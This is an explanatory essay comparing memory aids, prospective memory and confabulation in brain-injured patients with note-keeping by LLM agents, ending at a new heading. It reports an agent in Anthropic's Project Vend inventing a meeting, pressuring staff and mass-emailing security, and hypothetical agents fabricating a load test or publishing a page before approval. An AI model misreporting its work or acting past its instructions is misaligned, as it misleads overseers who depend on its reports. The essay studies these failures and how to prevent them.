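Jamieson and colleagues also found that people who rated their own memory as poorer used more aids. This suggests that using aids depends partly on being aware of the deficit. A person who thinks her memory is fine, as the artist Lonni Sue Johnson did, has no reason to open a notebook. A.V., by contrast, knew that a brain injury had permanently affected his memory. Gopi and colleagues consider lack of awareness an especially difficult limitation of external aids, because the injury that makes a person need an aid can also keep them from recognizing that need. The postal survey probably understates the problem, since people who see nothing wrong with their memory are unlikely to fill in a questionnaire about it.

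Awareness of their impairment can also deter people from using memory aids. *Google Calendar*, a study of one man with severe memory problems, cites earlier research which found that people avoided these aids partly because they were an unpleasant reminder of the injury and threatened their sense of who they had been. An ordinary phone has an advantage here because people without memory problems use one too.

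The role of planning and organisation, which psychologists call executive ability, is less clear. People presumably need it to decide what to write down and to keep the entries in order, and those who plan poorly often use even paper aids unsystematically. A.V. and Angie were highly intelligent, and A.V. did well on tests of executive ability, while V.J.A., who had trouble planning, continued to depend on his wife. But these are only a few people, and Evans and colleagues found that one of the best predictors was attention, which is related to executive ability but distinct from it.

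Training can make up for some of what a person lacks, as Sohlberg and Mateer's patient showed. Notes also help only if the reader believes them, and Wearing did not believe his. Neither survey dealt with this condition, but most patients evidently meet it, since calendars are so popular.

### Which of these conditions agents meet

Some of the conditions are easy for an agent to meet because a program can meet them on its behalf. One line in the standing instructions can tell the model about its deficit, and the model has no pride or former self that would make it deny it. The agent in *Can an LLM dream?* consulted and maintained its notes every day, but the experiment was designed to have it do so. The experimenters' program did for the agent roughly what V.J.A.'s wife did for him, so the result doesn't show that an agent will open the right file when it has to choose for itself. The museum's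 agent had that choice on Tuesday and never opened the file about tickets.

Reading the notes once in the morning may also not be enough. A.V. checked his calendar throughout the day. An agent's notes stay in its context window once loaded, but by the afternoon they may be beneath many pages of logs, or compaction may have shortened them. Some models use only a small part of a long context window effectively, so an entry can be in the window and still have no effect.

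Agents acquire habits differently from these patients. The 19-year-old acquired the notebook habit over six months of practice, and A.V. taught himself to use one new phone after another. An agent with fixed weights starts every session with whatever note-keeping habits its developers trained into it, plus any written instructions. If the museum's manager reorganises the files, the agent will be as unfamiliar with the new arrangement on Friday as it was on Monday, unless someone has described it in the notes. But developers who manage to train good habits into a model have to do it only once, because every copy then has them.

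The last issue is belief, and here the museum's manager probably has to worry about the opposite of Wearing's problem. Wearing had a vivid impression that contradicted his diary, and he trusted the impression. The agent has no impression of earlier sessions to compare with its notes, so it can easily accept too much of what it reads, including Monday's guess about the gallery plug-in.

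## Remembering to act and to consult the notes

An agent can trust its notes and still read them too late. The museum's exhibition banner has to come down on Friday at five, and at that moment someone or something has to connect the time with the entry in the main file. This requires prospective memory, the psychological term for remembering to carry out an intention at a later time or when a certain event occurs.

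To act on an intention while busy with something else, a person has to watch for a cue, recall without prompting what she meant to do, and interrupt her activity to do it. *Characterizing cognitive aging in humans with links to animal models* distinguishes two kinds of task. In an event-based task, the cue is something she comes across, such as the bank where she wants to deposit a cheque. In a time-based task, such as turning off the stove in ten minutes, nothing around her marks the moment, so she has to keep track of the time herself. *An investigation into prospective memory in children with developmental dyslexia* adds a last step, which is remembering that she has done it, because otherwise she may do it again.

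Keeping an intention, noticing when to act and recalling what to do can fail separately. *Prospective Memory Impairment and Executive Dysfunction in Prefrontal Lobe Damaged Patients* describes two people with damage at the front of the brain who had to carry out several actions after a certain time had passed. One never began without a prompt, and the other remembered only once that there was something to do, while healthy people remembered between three and four times on average. But after a prompt from the examiner, the first patient correctly carried out 15 actions, about as many as healthy people did. These patients still had the intention but did not notice when to act. Someone with dense amnesia is worse off because they lose the intention itself after a distraction.

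### What a pager adds to a notebook

A notebook can store an intention and its details, but unlike a device that beeps, it can't alert its owner when it's time to act. Zemsky and Gillen (2025), in *Compensatory Strategies to Improve Functional Cognition Post-Stroke*, report that people with brain injuries completed 82% of their chosen tasks with Google Calendar and 55% with an ordinary diary. The comparison included only twelve people, but each used both aids. They found the timed text alerts the most useful feature.

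The best evidence comes from a larger trial of NeuroPage, a service that sends reminders to a pager at set times. Staff enter the schedule, so the wearer has nothing to program. The trial, published in 2001, included 143 people aged 8 to 83, most of whom had had a head injury or a stroke. They chose everyday tasks they needed help remembering, such as taking medicine or keeping appointments. After two weeks without a pager, a randomly chosen group wore one for seven weeks and then gave it back. The others waited seven weeks and then received theirs. More than 80% of those who completed the trial did significantly better with the pager than before it.

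The researchers later published separate figures for the 63 people with head injuries. The table gives the share of tasks they achieved.

| Group | First two weeks | End of first seven-week period | End of second seven-week period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pager first | 47% | 72%, with pager | 67%, after returning it |
| Waiting first | 48% | 49%, still waiting | 74%, with pager |

The people who were waiting hardly improved, so recovery and researchers' attention can't explain the increase. Even with the pager, people missed more than a quarter of their tasks.

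The first group kept most of its gain after returning the pagers. This is surprising because an aid that only compensates should stop helping when it is gone, as was assumed in RR's smartphone study. *Compensatory strategies for acquired disorders of memory and planning* (2008) reported that pattern in the trial's 36 stroke patients, who improved with the pager and fell back to their starting level without it. They were older than the head-injury group, had been ill for less time and had more trouble with planning and organisation. Among the people with head injuries, too, those with more such trouble kept less of the benefit. The gain probably lasted because seven weeks of prompts let some people establish a routine that continued without the pager. An agent with fixed weights can't do this, so if the museum cancels its reminders, the earlier ones won't improve the agent's next session.

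The pager also helped a woman whose memory was normal. Fish, Manly and Wilson (2007), in *Long-term compensatory treatment of organizational deficits*, studied R.P., who had a brain haemorrhage at 42 and since then had often failed to do things she knew about and wanted to do. At 60 she needed about five hours to get ready in the morning. The researchers gave her a paper checklist, and later a pager that received fourteen messages a day. She filled in the checklist diligently, but it didn't shorten her mornings. With the pager she was ready an hour sooner and took all her medicine without prompting from her husband. When the researchers took the pager away, she immediately returned to her old level.

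Both the checklist and the pager gave R.P. the right instructions. Fish and colleagues suggest that the pager worked better because it could interrupt her during the wrong activity, whereas she probably looked at the checklist between activities. They also think she may have obeyed the pager messages because the messages seemed to come from another person. She had once replaced an earlier pager with an organiser that she programmed herself, and had gradually stopped using the organiser.

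*Google Calendar* cites a study in which text alerts helped two people with milder memory problems but not three others with more severe memory and planning problems. Prompts seem to work best when they are specific. In a randomised trial with 74 people, a programme that encouraged them to review their intentions in general raised the share they achieved by only 3.7 percentage points.

An alert also has to be set for a particular time, and many intentions aren't tied to one. The man in *Google Calendar* often forgot to pass on messages to his wife, and nobody could know in advance when a message would come. The study proposes a daily alert asking him whether anything had come up that he should tell her. This turns an event-based intention into a time-based one, though with some delay.

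### Schedules and triggers

The museum's agent doesn't run between sessions, so it can't keep track of the time then at all. Without outside help, it will fail at every time-based intention that falls between sessions. These failures are among the easiest to prevent with a scheduler, an ordinary program that starts a session at a set time with a set message. The scheduler fills the roles of both the NeuroPage staff and the pager. If the manager schedules a session for Friday at five with the message "take down the exhibition banner", the agent doesn't have to remember the banner or look for the entry about it. It also doesn't have to interrupt another activity, which R.P. found difficult.

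Programs can also start a session in response to some events, such as when an email arrives from a particular address or the website stops responding. But a simple program can't recognise every event. If the manager asks to hear about anything that might embarrass the museum, no address or error code marks the relevant email, so the agent has to recognise the cue while doing other work.

### TriggerBench

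*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,265 tasks to test how language models respond to unannounced cues. In one task, a user mentions that his cello is in the trunk of the taxi but doesn't ask for a reminder. The conversation moves on, and eventually he writes that he has arrived. A good reply mentions the cello. Some tasks add a distracting request to the last message. In others, the user has already dealt with the problem, and a good reply doesn't bring it up. GPT-4o, one of the models tested, graded the replies.

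| OpenAI model | Gave a needed reminder | Gave it despite another request | Stayed silent when no reminder was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63% | 22% | 83% |
| GPT-5.2, no extended reasoning | 90% | 65% | 43% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 98% | 92% | 44% |

Reasoning greatly reduced missed reminders, but GPT-5.2 also brought up matters that were already settled more than half the time. A manager who receives that many needless warnings may stop reading them. All these models are older than the best ones of late 2026, so the differences between conditions are more informative than the scores.

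When Zhang and colleagues took the same conversations and asked GPT-4o directly for the fact, such as where the cello was, it answered at least 98% of the questions correctly, even with 100,000 tokens of conversation. But its rate of unprompted reminders fell from over 90% in the shortest conversations to under 40% in the longest. The two patients similarly knew what to do as soon as the examiner prompted them. Their brain damage doesn't explain why GPT-4o failed, but the results show that an agent, too, can have a note in its context window and still not act on it.

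Demanding work before the cue seems to make models less likely to give a reminder. When a different model had to solve a competition mathematics problem first, it gave about 76% of the reminders after its shortest solutions and about 40% after its longest. Among solutions of equal length, it gave fewer reminders after wrong ones than after correct ones.

The failure isn't fundamental, because the text that calls for a reminder is available to the model. Better models may use it more reliably, and wording already makes a large difference. Zhang and colleagues rewrote some early messages so that the user asked for a warning but didn't say when it would be needed. On tasks about things left in a risky state, like the cello, GPT-4.1's success rose from 57% to 100%. In conversations of 40,000 tokens, it rose from under a third to 81%.

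Clinicians give patients similar advice. Zemsky and Gillen recommend plans that tie an action to a cue, such as "when I brush my teeth in the morning, then I will take my medications". An agent's notes can use the same form. If a note reads only "The exhibition closes on Friday", a later session has to work out that the banner will then be out of date. The note "when the exhibition closes, take down the banner" avoids this by including both the cue and the action.

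### Finding a commitment when nothing resembles it

The examples so far have had the intention somewhere in the context window. If it is instead in a file that the program doesn't load, the agent depends on retrieval, which can miss it because a cue like "I've arrived" hardly resembles a remark about a cello. In *TriggerBench*, GPT-4.1 handled 60% of all tasks correctly with the whole conversation in its window, but only 52% when a standard search selected passages for it. A system that always kept important facts in the window and searched for the rest reached 62%. That is only slightly better than including the whole conversation, but such a system can also work when the full history no longer fits.

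Groff (2026), in *Memory That Looks Forward*, tried to repair the search itself. His system keeps a separate ledger of commitments, each with a date or a condition. When a commitment comes due, the system raises the rank of the notes linked to it:

score = similarity × (1 + W·b)

Here b is 1 if the note belongs to a commitment that is due and still open, and 0 otherwise. W, normally 0.3, sets the strength of the boost. A boosted note with a similarity of 0.50 to the current message therefore scores 0.65 and ranks above an unboosted note at 0.60. A note with almost no similarity stays near the bottom even with the boost, so the ledger can't fill the results with irrelevant commitments.

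Groff tested this on 48 artificial dialogues modelled on *TriggerBench*. In 22 hard tasks, ordinary search never placed the commitment among the first five results, while search with the boost did so in 21. In 53 tasks where the commitment had already been settled, the system never wrongly promoted it. Its record on false alarms was better than GPT-5.2's, but its task was easier because Groff built the ledger from the answer key. A real system would have to recognise commitments as people make them and notice when they are settled. The part that matched conditions to events also missed three of sixteen reworded cues.

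Groff concludes that searching by resemblance is enough most of the time, because only 17% of his dialogues in one batch and 29% in the other were hard. His results are less reassuring, because ordinary search also failed to return the relevant intention in its first five results in 33 of the 74 easier tasks. However well search works, the ledger can only contain intentions that someone has expressed.

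### "Do not publish before the client approves"

Suppose that the following week a brewery hires the museum's hall for a concert. On Monday the manager asks the agent to prepare a web page about it and adds, "Do not publish before the client approves." The agent writes the page and goes on to other jobs until its context window is nearly full. Compaction then replaces the morning's record with a summary, which includes the line "Concert page finished." The agent copies this into the main file.

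On Thursday the manager asks the agent to publish all finished pages and to fix a link in the newsletter. The agent reads that the concert page is finished, and publishes it.

The summary was accurate, and the agent read its notes and followed its latest instruction. Its prospective memory failed at the stage of keeping the intention. A prohibition is easy to leave out of a summary because obeying it produces no work to report. Groff cites research finding that systems that select memories for their usefulness tend to forget constraints. The loss is also hard to detect, because Thursday's request looks complete without the prohibition. If the summary had left out the address of the hall, the agent would have noticed when it needed the address.

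One more line saying whether the page was ready to publish or waiting for approval could have prevented this failure. The safest place for that line is outside the record that compaction shortens. The manager can put it in the standing instructions, which the program can reload after every compaction and at the start of each session. She can also have the agent write such conditions into the main file as soon as it receives them, before the context window fills.

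Thursday's session would then have the prohibition in its context window but would still have to apply it. Rules that allow one thing only after another were among the easiest in *TriggerBench*, probably because the later message tends to repeat words from the rule. With 40,000 tokens of conversation and an explicit request for a warning, GPT-4.1 caught 98% of violations, but only 84% when the last message also contained another request. The manager's message on Thursday, with its broken link, is of this second kind, and it doesn't mention the concert or the brewery.

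She can avoid relying on recognition by attaching the condition to the action. If the website's software blocks publication of the page until someone has recorded an approval, the agent's attempt to publish becomes the cue, and a program can detect it every time. A session scheduled for Wednesday can check whether the brewery has replied, and a trigger can start another session when the brewery's email arrives.

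The agent, or the manager, still has to judge what the email means. If the brewery writes on Wednesday, "Lovely, but the doors open at seven", it has probably approved the page with one correction, but it may expect to see the page again. If the entry is only "Brewery replied on Wednesday", the agent would have to guess in Thursday's session what the brewery wanted.

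## Confabulation in patients and in agents

When a patient gives a false account in good faith, clinicians call it a confabulation. An agent can give a similar account when its notes are incomplete. If it reads "Brewery replied on Wednesday", it can tell the manager that it doesn't know what the brewery wanted. But it could also report that the brewery rang, liked the page and asked for one small correction, though its notes contain no record of a call.

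### What separates confabulation from other false accounts

People who confabulate believe their stories and may act on them, whereas liars believe the truth is different from what they say. Ordinary memory errors are harder than lies to distinguish from confabulation because they are sincere too. According to *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, anyone can have false memories, while researchers have mostly linked confabulation to brain damage and memory disorders. But healthy people can also produce milder forms of confabulation, so the two differ partly in degree.

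A confabulation can be true, so falsehood is not a reliable sign of one. Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, points out that a patient with no access to his own life history may give his correct age by luck. Some philosophers therefore define confabulation as an account without good grounds, but Bernecker finds exceptions to this definition too. For example, a confabulated story may fit perfectly with everything else the patient believes, and some theories accept that as good grounds.

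Bernecker proposes a causal test for confabulation, which is to consider whether the person would now give a different account if the past had been different. He imagines Jane, whose depression makes her remember every friendly person she meets as unfriendly. She then meets someone who dislikes her. Her memory of the meeting is correct, but only by accident, because she would have had the same memory of someone who liked her. By this test, H.M. was probably confabulating, in a mild way, when he denied having spoken to anyone that day, because he would presumably have said the same whether or not he had just talked to a doctor.

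Twin Otto walks to 51st Street because his notebook gives the wrong address for the museum. He is not confabulating, because his mistake depends on what he wrote, and with the right address he would have gone to the right street. Bernecker classes getting information back from a diary as relearning and doesn't count it as an error of memory, although someone who mistakes what he has read for a memory has confused its source.

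### Four clinical forms

*Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) distinguishes four forms of confabulation. A memory test can provoke the simplest form, in which a patient recalls a word that was not on the list. Momentary confabulations are false statements in conversation, often in reply to a question such as what the patient had for dinner. They are usually plausible, and clinicians report them more often than any other form. Fantastic confabulations are not plausible at all, and they are rare outside severe confusion, dementia and psychosis.

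In the fourth form, patients act on their false ideas. One of Schnider's patients, a retired psychiatrist, was in hospital after an artery in her brain burst. She was convinced that she worked there and repeatedly left her therapy sessions to see patients. A young lawyer with brain inflammation searched desperately for her files because she thought she was due in court. Such ideas usually come from real experiences, mostly habits. The psychiatrist had seen patients for years before she retired.

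### Why some patients confabulate

Schnider attributes this last form to a failure of what he calls reality filtering. People constantly think of things that have nothing to do with their present situation. According to Schnider, in a healthy brain an area on the underside of the frontal lobes signals which of these thoughts do not apply now, 200 to 300 milliseconds after the thought arises and before the person has recognised what it is about. Without the signal, a memory of seeing patients feels like a current duty. The brain then stores the thought again as something real, so the patient may later recall events she has only talked about.

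He tests this by showing patients a long series of pictures, some of which appear more than once, and asking them to identify the repeats. In the first run they can rely on familiarity, because only the repeats look familiar. In the second run they see the same set again, so every picture looks familiar and they have to tell which ones they have already seen in that run. Patients who acted on their confabulations wrongly identified far more pictures as repeats in the second run, even when it came half an hour or more after the first. Healthy people and other amnesic patients did about as well as in the first run. When individual patients recovered this ability, they also stopped confabulating.

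A second account is that confabulation results from a failure of source memory, the ability to know where a remembered item came from, for example whether it was observed, told or guessed. If this fails, a person may mistake something she imagined for something she did. Schnider objects that tests of source memory, which require deliberate effort, have not distinguished confabulating patients from other patients. He thinks the filter works earlier and that source memory probably depends on it.

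Other researchers blame a fault in how patients check what comes to mind. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* (Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues, 2017) describes this theory, in which the check has two stages. The first is preconscious. It assesses whether a memory is relevant and produces a feeling that it is right. In the second, the person deliberately searches for further evidence. The lawyer's idea about the court might have passed the first stage because it felt right, and the second because she never considered why she was in a hospital. Schnider accepts that poor checking may contribute in some patients. He also accepts an older idea, that people invent things to cover embarrassing gaps, but only for some momentary confabulations and not for those that patients act on.

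The evidence for reality filtering is good, but it covers only the fourth form. Few patients with momentary confabulations do badly on the picture test, and most people with damage in the relevant area never develop lasting confusion about reality. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* lists more than 20 brain areas where damage can lead to confabulation of some kind. The theories may therefore be explaining different things that are all called confabulation.

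None of these accounts treats amnesia as sufficient for confabulation. Schnider compared patients who acted on their confabulations with patients who had equally severe amnesia but did not confabulate. The two groups did not differ in executive ability either. Damage around the hippocampus limits how much a person can store, but in his view damage further forward in the brain determines whether they confuse an old memory with the present.

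### Checking patients' stories against the facts

Triviño and colleagues describe an earlier case in which a patient recorded confabulations in a diary. Therapists compared the entries with reality and confronted the patient with the differences, whereas Clive Wearing judged his diary by his own impressions. The therapists considered the patient's unawareness of the problem the central difficulty. The patient improved after 76 sessions over three months, but was also receiving conventional rehabilitation, so nobody can tell how much the diary contributed.

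Triviño and colleagues designed a shorter treatment for their own trial and left out diaries, which many patients who confabulate consider useless or can't use. They recruited 20 people at a hospital in Granada between 2013 and 2015. All had confabulated for at least three months after a brain injury and acted on their false ideas, for instance by trying to leave for work. Ten had nine sessions over three weeks. The other ten were on a waiting list during that time and were due to have the sessions afterwards.

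In each session the patient studied twelve items, such as words, news stories or photographs from her own life. She tried to recall them immediately and again ten minutes later, and said whether she had seen, heard or imagined each one. The therapist pointed out every error and showed her the original items again so that she had no reason to doubt the correction. The therapist also told her that "not answering is better than guessing". Tests before and after the three weeks used different items and included no feedback.

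| Average number per patient | Treated: before | Treated: after | Waiting: before | Waiting: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulations | 30.0 | 8.1 | 29.9 | 35.5 |
| Correct answers | 22.0 | 42.6 | 20.9 | 22.0 |
| Questions left unanswered | 26.3 | 22.3 | 29.5 | 19.2 |

The effect size in the treated group was 2.85 for confabulations and 1.25 for correct answers. Effect size compares the average change with the spread among patients, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. The patients left about as many questions unanswered as before, so they did not improve simply by saying less. Nine of the ten treated patients stopped acting on confabulations, while everyone on the waiting list continued to do so. The treated patients were still poor at learning and recalling a list of words, which is further evidence that amnesia and confabulation are separate problems.

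The trial has several weaknesses. Triviño and colleagues did not assign patients at random. They assigned them in turn at first, but some people on the waiting list left hospital before they could complete the treatment, so the team began putting patients from the city of Granada on the waiting list and treating patients from other towns first. Five of the ten people on the waiting list never completed the treatment. All five had finished the waiting period, so the main comparison is unaffected, but only the other five could show whether later treatment worked. It did, and their average fell to 11 confabulations.

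The therapist also knew which group each patient was in, and the waiting patients received no comparable attention. Only two people took a follow-up test more than three months after treatment. The waiting group got slightly worse, so recovery over time can't explain the results. Still, a larger randomised trial might well find a smaller effect.

Other evidence on treatment is weaker still. *Interventions for confabulation* (Francis, MacCallum and Pierce, 2022) reviewed 11 studies and found that most of the treatments reduced confabulations, but most of the studies were of poor quality. *Exploring the clinical management of confabulation within neuropsychology services* (Brooks, 2022) found 13 studies, mostly case studies, with 132 participants in total.

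Families also contradict patients who confabulate, usually without success. Triviño and colleagues warn that unsystematic feedback seems to strengthen confabulations. They point out that relatives can seldom prove what happened, that patients defend one invented story with another, and that some confabulations are partly true. Patients may also trust a therapist more than a relative. Encephalitis International similarly advises carers, in its factsheet *Confabulation* (1999), that repeatedly challenging the person does not work and can cause agitation. It recommends occasional, gentle reminders of the correct date instead.

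This advice is compatible with the trial, in which the therapist corrected every error but could always show the patient the original item. It is less certain that unsystematic correction makes confabulation worse. The waiting group confabulated more after three weeks, but the researchers did not vary how relatives responded to them.

### Confabulation from notes

An agent confabulates when it combines true fragments from its notes with an invented account of what happened and presents the result as a record of the past.

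Suppose the museum expects a rush for concert tickets. The manager asks the agent whether it ran a load test last week, which checks how the ticket page handles many visitors at once. The only relevant note is "Tests passed", which the agent wrote in an earlier session after testing the links and the payment form. The table shows how the agent might answer, depending on what is in its context window.

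| In the context window | The agent's answer | How to classify it |
|---|---|---|
| "Tests passed" | Yes, on Tuesday, with 500 simulated visitors | Confabulation from notes |
| "Tests passed" | Some tests passed, but the notes don't say which | Accurate report |
| "Load test passed", which is false | Yes, according to the notes | Faithful repetition of a false note |
| "Link test passed, load test failed" | Yes, the load test passed | Ordinary error, if the agent mixed up the two results |
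| A log showing that no load test took place, and an instruction to reassure the manager at any cost | Yes | Closer to lying |

A bare "yes" in the first case would be hard to classify, because it might only be a hasty conclusion from the word "tests". Tuesday and the 500 visitors are easier to classify as confabulation, because no entry contains them. The answer would still be a confabulation even if the museum's web company happened to have run exactly that test on Tuesday.

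Bernecker has to defend his test against the objection that clinicians can't check what a patient would have said after a different past. Developers can come much closer to checking this with an agent. They can copy the session, change the entry to "Link test passed", and ask the same question many times. If the agent reports a load test just as often as before, its answer doesn't depend on the entry.

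The manager can't tell from the agent's extra details whether a load test took place, because the entry "Tests passed" could have been written with or without one.

Both failures here can be compensated for. A better entry would list each test and the location of its results. But some entries will always be incomplete, so the standing instructions should also tell the agent to separate what the notes contain from what it infers, and to say when the notes don't settle a question. These instructions, much like the therapist's advice about guessing, can keep the agent from giving a false result, although they can't recover one that nobody recorded.

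### Notes about the wrong task

A false account may also enter the notes when the agent explains its own failures. Dixit, Kamal and Oates studied this in *Honest Lying* (2026), using existing logs from Reflexion. In this method, a language model writes a short reflection after each failed attempt at a task and reads it before the next attempt. The model was GPT-3.5, already several years old by then, and its tasks were household chores in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. After a failure, the model was told only that it had failed and had to work out why.

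To find tasks on which the model had stopped learning, Dixit and colleagues measured how often it repeated itself:

repetition rate = reflections that nearly copy an earlier one / all reflections after the first

A reflection counts as a near copy if its text is at least 85% similar to an earlier one. If an agent writes eleven reflections and five of the last ten are near copies, its near-copy rate is 0.5. Dixit and colleagues call the memory for a task "frozen" when this rate is 0.5 or higher. The model wrote at least one reflection on 50 tasks, and 16 of those tasks had frozen memories.

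None of the 121 reflections on those 16 tasks mentioned the object that its task was about. In one task, the model had to cool a mug and put it in the coffee machine. All 14 reflections on that task were about a tomato and a microwave, although every attempt began with the correct instructions.

The tomato is a good example of an invented account, but the measure is crude. It counts a reflection as confabulated whenever it leaves out the object, even if the reflection is merely vague and contains nothing false. As Dixit and colleagues acknowledge, it would also miss a reflection that names the mug but invents a reason for the failure.

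The reflections improved when a simple program took over part of the diagnosis from the model. The program went through the log of each failed attempt, picked out the actions that had no effect or that the model kept repeating, and put them in the prompt for the next reflection. After this change, 134 of 156 reflections (86%) named the right object, and the average repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10. Part of this improvement was to be expected, because the new prompt also restated the task and told the model to name the exact objects.

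With the repair, the model solved 3 of the 16 tasks within ten attempts, only one more than when Dixit and colleagues wiped its memory before each attempt or when they had it quote the failed step before making a new plan. GPT-4o-mini, a somewhat newer model, named the right object in all 142 of its reflections without the repair, but it also solved only 2 tasks. Most of the tasks seem to have been too hard for these models whatever their notes contained.

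Two tasks are the main evidence that the false notes did harm. The model solved both at the first attempt without memory, but had needed seven and eight attempts with it. The figures for the other tasks are confusing. Dixit and colleagues report that the model solved none of the 16 with its original memory, yet they also list how many attempts it needed for each, and twelve of them took ten or fewer. If the list is right, the model did better with its supposedly false notes than with none. It would be strange for the model to succeed at a task about a mug when its notes were about a tomato, so the finding of 0 in 121 needs checking against the original logs.

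Dixit and colleagues think uninformative feedback is the underlying cause. In programming tasks, where the model could see exactly which automatic check had failed, only 4 of 23 problems had frozen memories. In an online shopping task, where the model learned only whether it had succeeded, 55 of 67 did. This comparison is only suggestive because the tasks differ in many other ways. When they applied their repair to the four frozen programming problems, the model solved two, the same number as before. Still, the explanation fits the results from Granada, where patients improved after someone showed them exactly what they had got wrong.

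### A meeting that never took place

In a better-known case from 2025, the AI company Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers. It kept notes because the shop's full history would not have fit in its context window.

According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, on 31 March the agent referred to a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, where no such person worked. When a real employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to look for another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the family in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it said it would deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees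 objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and the agent tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff.

Then the agent noticed that it was 1 April. Its notes now described a meeting with Anthropic security where it had supposedly learned that someone had modified it, as an April Fool's joke, to believe it was a person. Anthropic confirms that no such meeting took place. The agent gave this explanation to employees and went back to running the shop.

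The entry closely fits the definition of confabulation from notes. The date, the agent's strange claims and its attempts to reach the security staff were all real. The invented meeting connected them into a story that explained the whole episode. Any later session that read the entry could have repeated it faithfully without inventing anything.

When an employee challenged the agent's first story, it produced a second. This may be a further parallel with patients, but it was a single episode, and Anthropic does not know what triggered it or why it ended. The agent had also been told some untrue things about its situation. For example, its instructions mentioned email, but it was communicating through the messaging service Slack.

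Anthropic's follow-up *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better records of customers and stock, and a rule that the agent had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic considers the enforced checks among the most effective changes. The shop did much better, and the follow-up mentions no new invented meeting, though it reports plenty of other mistakes. Because so much changed at once, we cannot tell whether the checks, the records or the better models were responsible.

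### Whether the clinical word fits

"Confabulation" describes some of what agents do. It is more exact than "hallucination", the usual word for any false statement by a language model, because it refers to a false account of the past. Dixit and colleagues instead reserve "memory confabulation" for false content that an agent stores and acts on again, and treat hallucination as an error in a single response. Clinicians don't require the false content to be stored or reused, and count a single false answer about last night's dinner as confabulation.

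"In good faith" is harder to apply to a model than to a patient, because we can't assume that a model believes what it writes. In practice, an agent's account may count as given in good faith if the agent was neither told to mislead anyone nor rewarded for it, and if it gives the same account when it has nothing to gain from it.

Confabulation is a poor explanation for agents' errors, because its severe forms require more than the memory loss that patients and agents share. One could compare the psychiatrist's failed filter to an agent that treats an old entry as current, but a date beside the entry may be enough to prevent the agent's error. The psychiatrist's belief persisted even though the hospital around her showed that she was a patient.

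The momentary form is a closer match because it occurs when there is a gap in memory and a question seems to require an answer. But a gap in memory can't explain the reflections about the tomato, because the mug was in the instructions every time.

The treatment only partly carries over to agents. Comparing each claim with the original evidence should help whatever caused the error, and so should allowing the agent to leave a question unanswered. But the patients in Granada still did better in tests after the feedback had stopped, while an agent with fixed weights would need the lesson added to its instructions or taught through further training.

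The therapist also had only twelve items to check and had chosen them herself. The museum's manager can't check a week of work that way, so she has to decide which claims matter enough to verify. If the agent tells her about a test with 500 simulated visitors, she needs the log of the test, because the agent can invent any further detail she asks for.

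## Why errors stay in memory once they are written down

If the agent copies its invented load test into the main file, in every later session it will read about the test as if it had happened. People with intact memory often catch such mistakes because they remember that they were guessing or that someone corrected them, but people with severe amnesia can't catch them this way.

In 1994 the psychologists Alan Baddeley and Barbara Wilson proposed that explicit memory serves to eliminate errors. Explicit memory involves conscious recollection and largely corresponds to declarative memory. Implicit memory affects behaviour without recollection, as when H.M. got better at mirror tracing. Giving an answer once makes it come to mind more easily the next time, whether it was right or wrong. This effect is called priming. Healthy learners also remember which answers were wrong and can reject them.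 People with amnesia have the priming without the recollection, so they may learn the mistakes they make.

If this is correct, people with amnesia should learn better when a teacher keeps them from making mistakes, an approach called errorless learning. All 16 people with amnesia in Baddeley and Wilson's study learned better this way.

### Guessing words

In *What is the locus of the errorless-learning advantage?*, Page, Wilson and colleagues later tested 23 people with lasting memory impairments. Fourteen had moderate impairments, and the other nine had severe impairments and could recall nothing of a short story after a delay.

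In the errorful form of the task, the experimenter says that she is thinking of a five-letter word beginning with WA and asks the participant to guess it. After three wrong guesses, she gives the answer and the participant writes it down. If someone guesses the word right away, she switches to another, so that nearly everyone makes mistakes. In the errorless form, she says that the word begins with BL and is BLIND, and the participant writes it down without guessing. Participants went through twelve words three times in each form, with about a week between the two forms. Afterwards, the experimenter gave them the first two letters of each word and asked for the rest.

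When asked directly for six of the words they had written down, the severely impaired group recalled an average of 1.9 after errorless learning and 0.7 after errorful learning. The moderately impaired group recalled 3.3 and 1.2, respectively. Avoiding errors more than doubled both groups' scores, though the scores remained low.

Both groups were much better at recognising words than at recalling them. In the first experiment, the wrong choices were all new words, and even the severely impaired group rejected most of them. A second experiment with 20 people, seven of whom had taken part in the first, added each person's own wrong guesses to the choices. The table shows how often, after errorful learning, participants said they had written a word down.

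| Type of word | Severe impairment | Moderate impairment |
|---|---|---|
| Correct word, which they had written down | 78% | 89% |
| Their own wrong guess, which they had not | 50% | 76% |
| New word | 9% | 11% |

They could tell that a word was familiar, but often not why. This is a failure of source memory, which Page and colleagues also tested directly. Participants rated some words for pleasantness and others for how easy they were to picture. A few minutes later, they had to say which rating they had given to each word they recognised. The severely impaired group got 60% right, which is not reliably better than the 50% expected from guessing. The moderately impaired group got 68% right, and eight people without memory problems got 91%.

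### The dispute over the mechanism

Hunkin and colleagues argued in 1998 that errorless learning works through what remains of explicit memory. They found that it helped participants recall the words, but found no benefit on a test of implicit memory, in which participants completed fragments such as "– – T – S –".

Page and colleagues object that the fragment test could not have detected a benefit. If the correct word was ARTIST and the participant had first guessed ARCHES and ARROWS, neither guess would fit the fragment, so neither could compete with the correct word, however strongly it came to mind.

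They also find it hard to see how explicit memory could produce the advantage of errorless learning. If explicit memory is detailed enough to separate the correct word from the wrong guesses, the guesses do no harm, so preventing them doesn't help. If it is too vague for that, it behaves just like implicit memory. The severely impaired group, which had almost no explicit memory, still benefited from errorless learning in both experiments.

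This is good evidence that the advantage doesn't require explicit memory, though explicit memory may contribute to it in people with milder impairments. The moderately impaired group seemed to benefit more in the first experiment, but not in the second. Wilson co-wrote both the original study and this defence of it. Which account is right matters little for agents, because on either one errors do harm when the learner can't tell them from correct answers.

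### Guesses that look like observations

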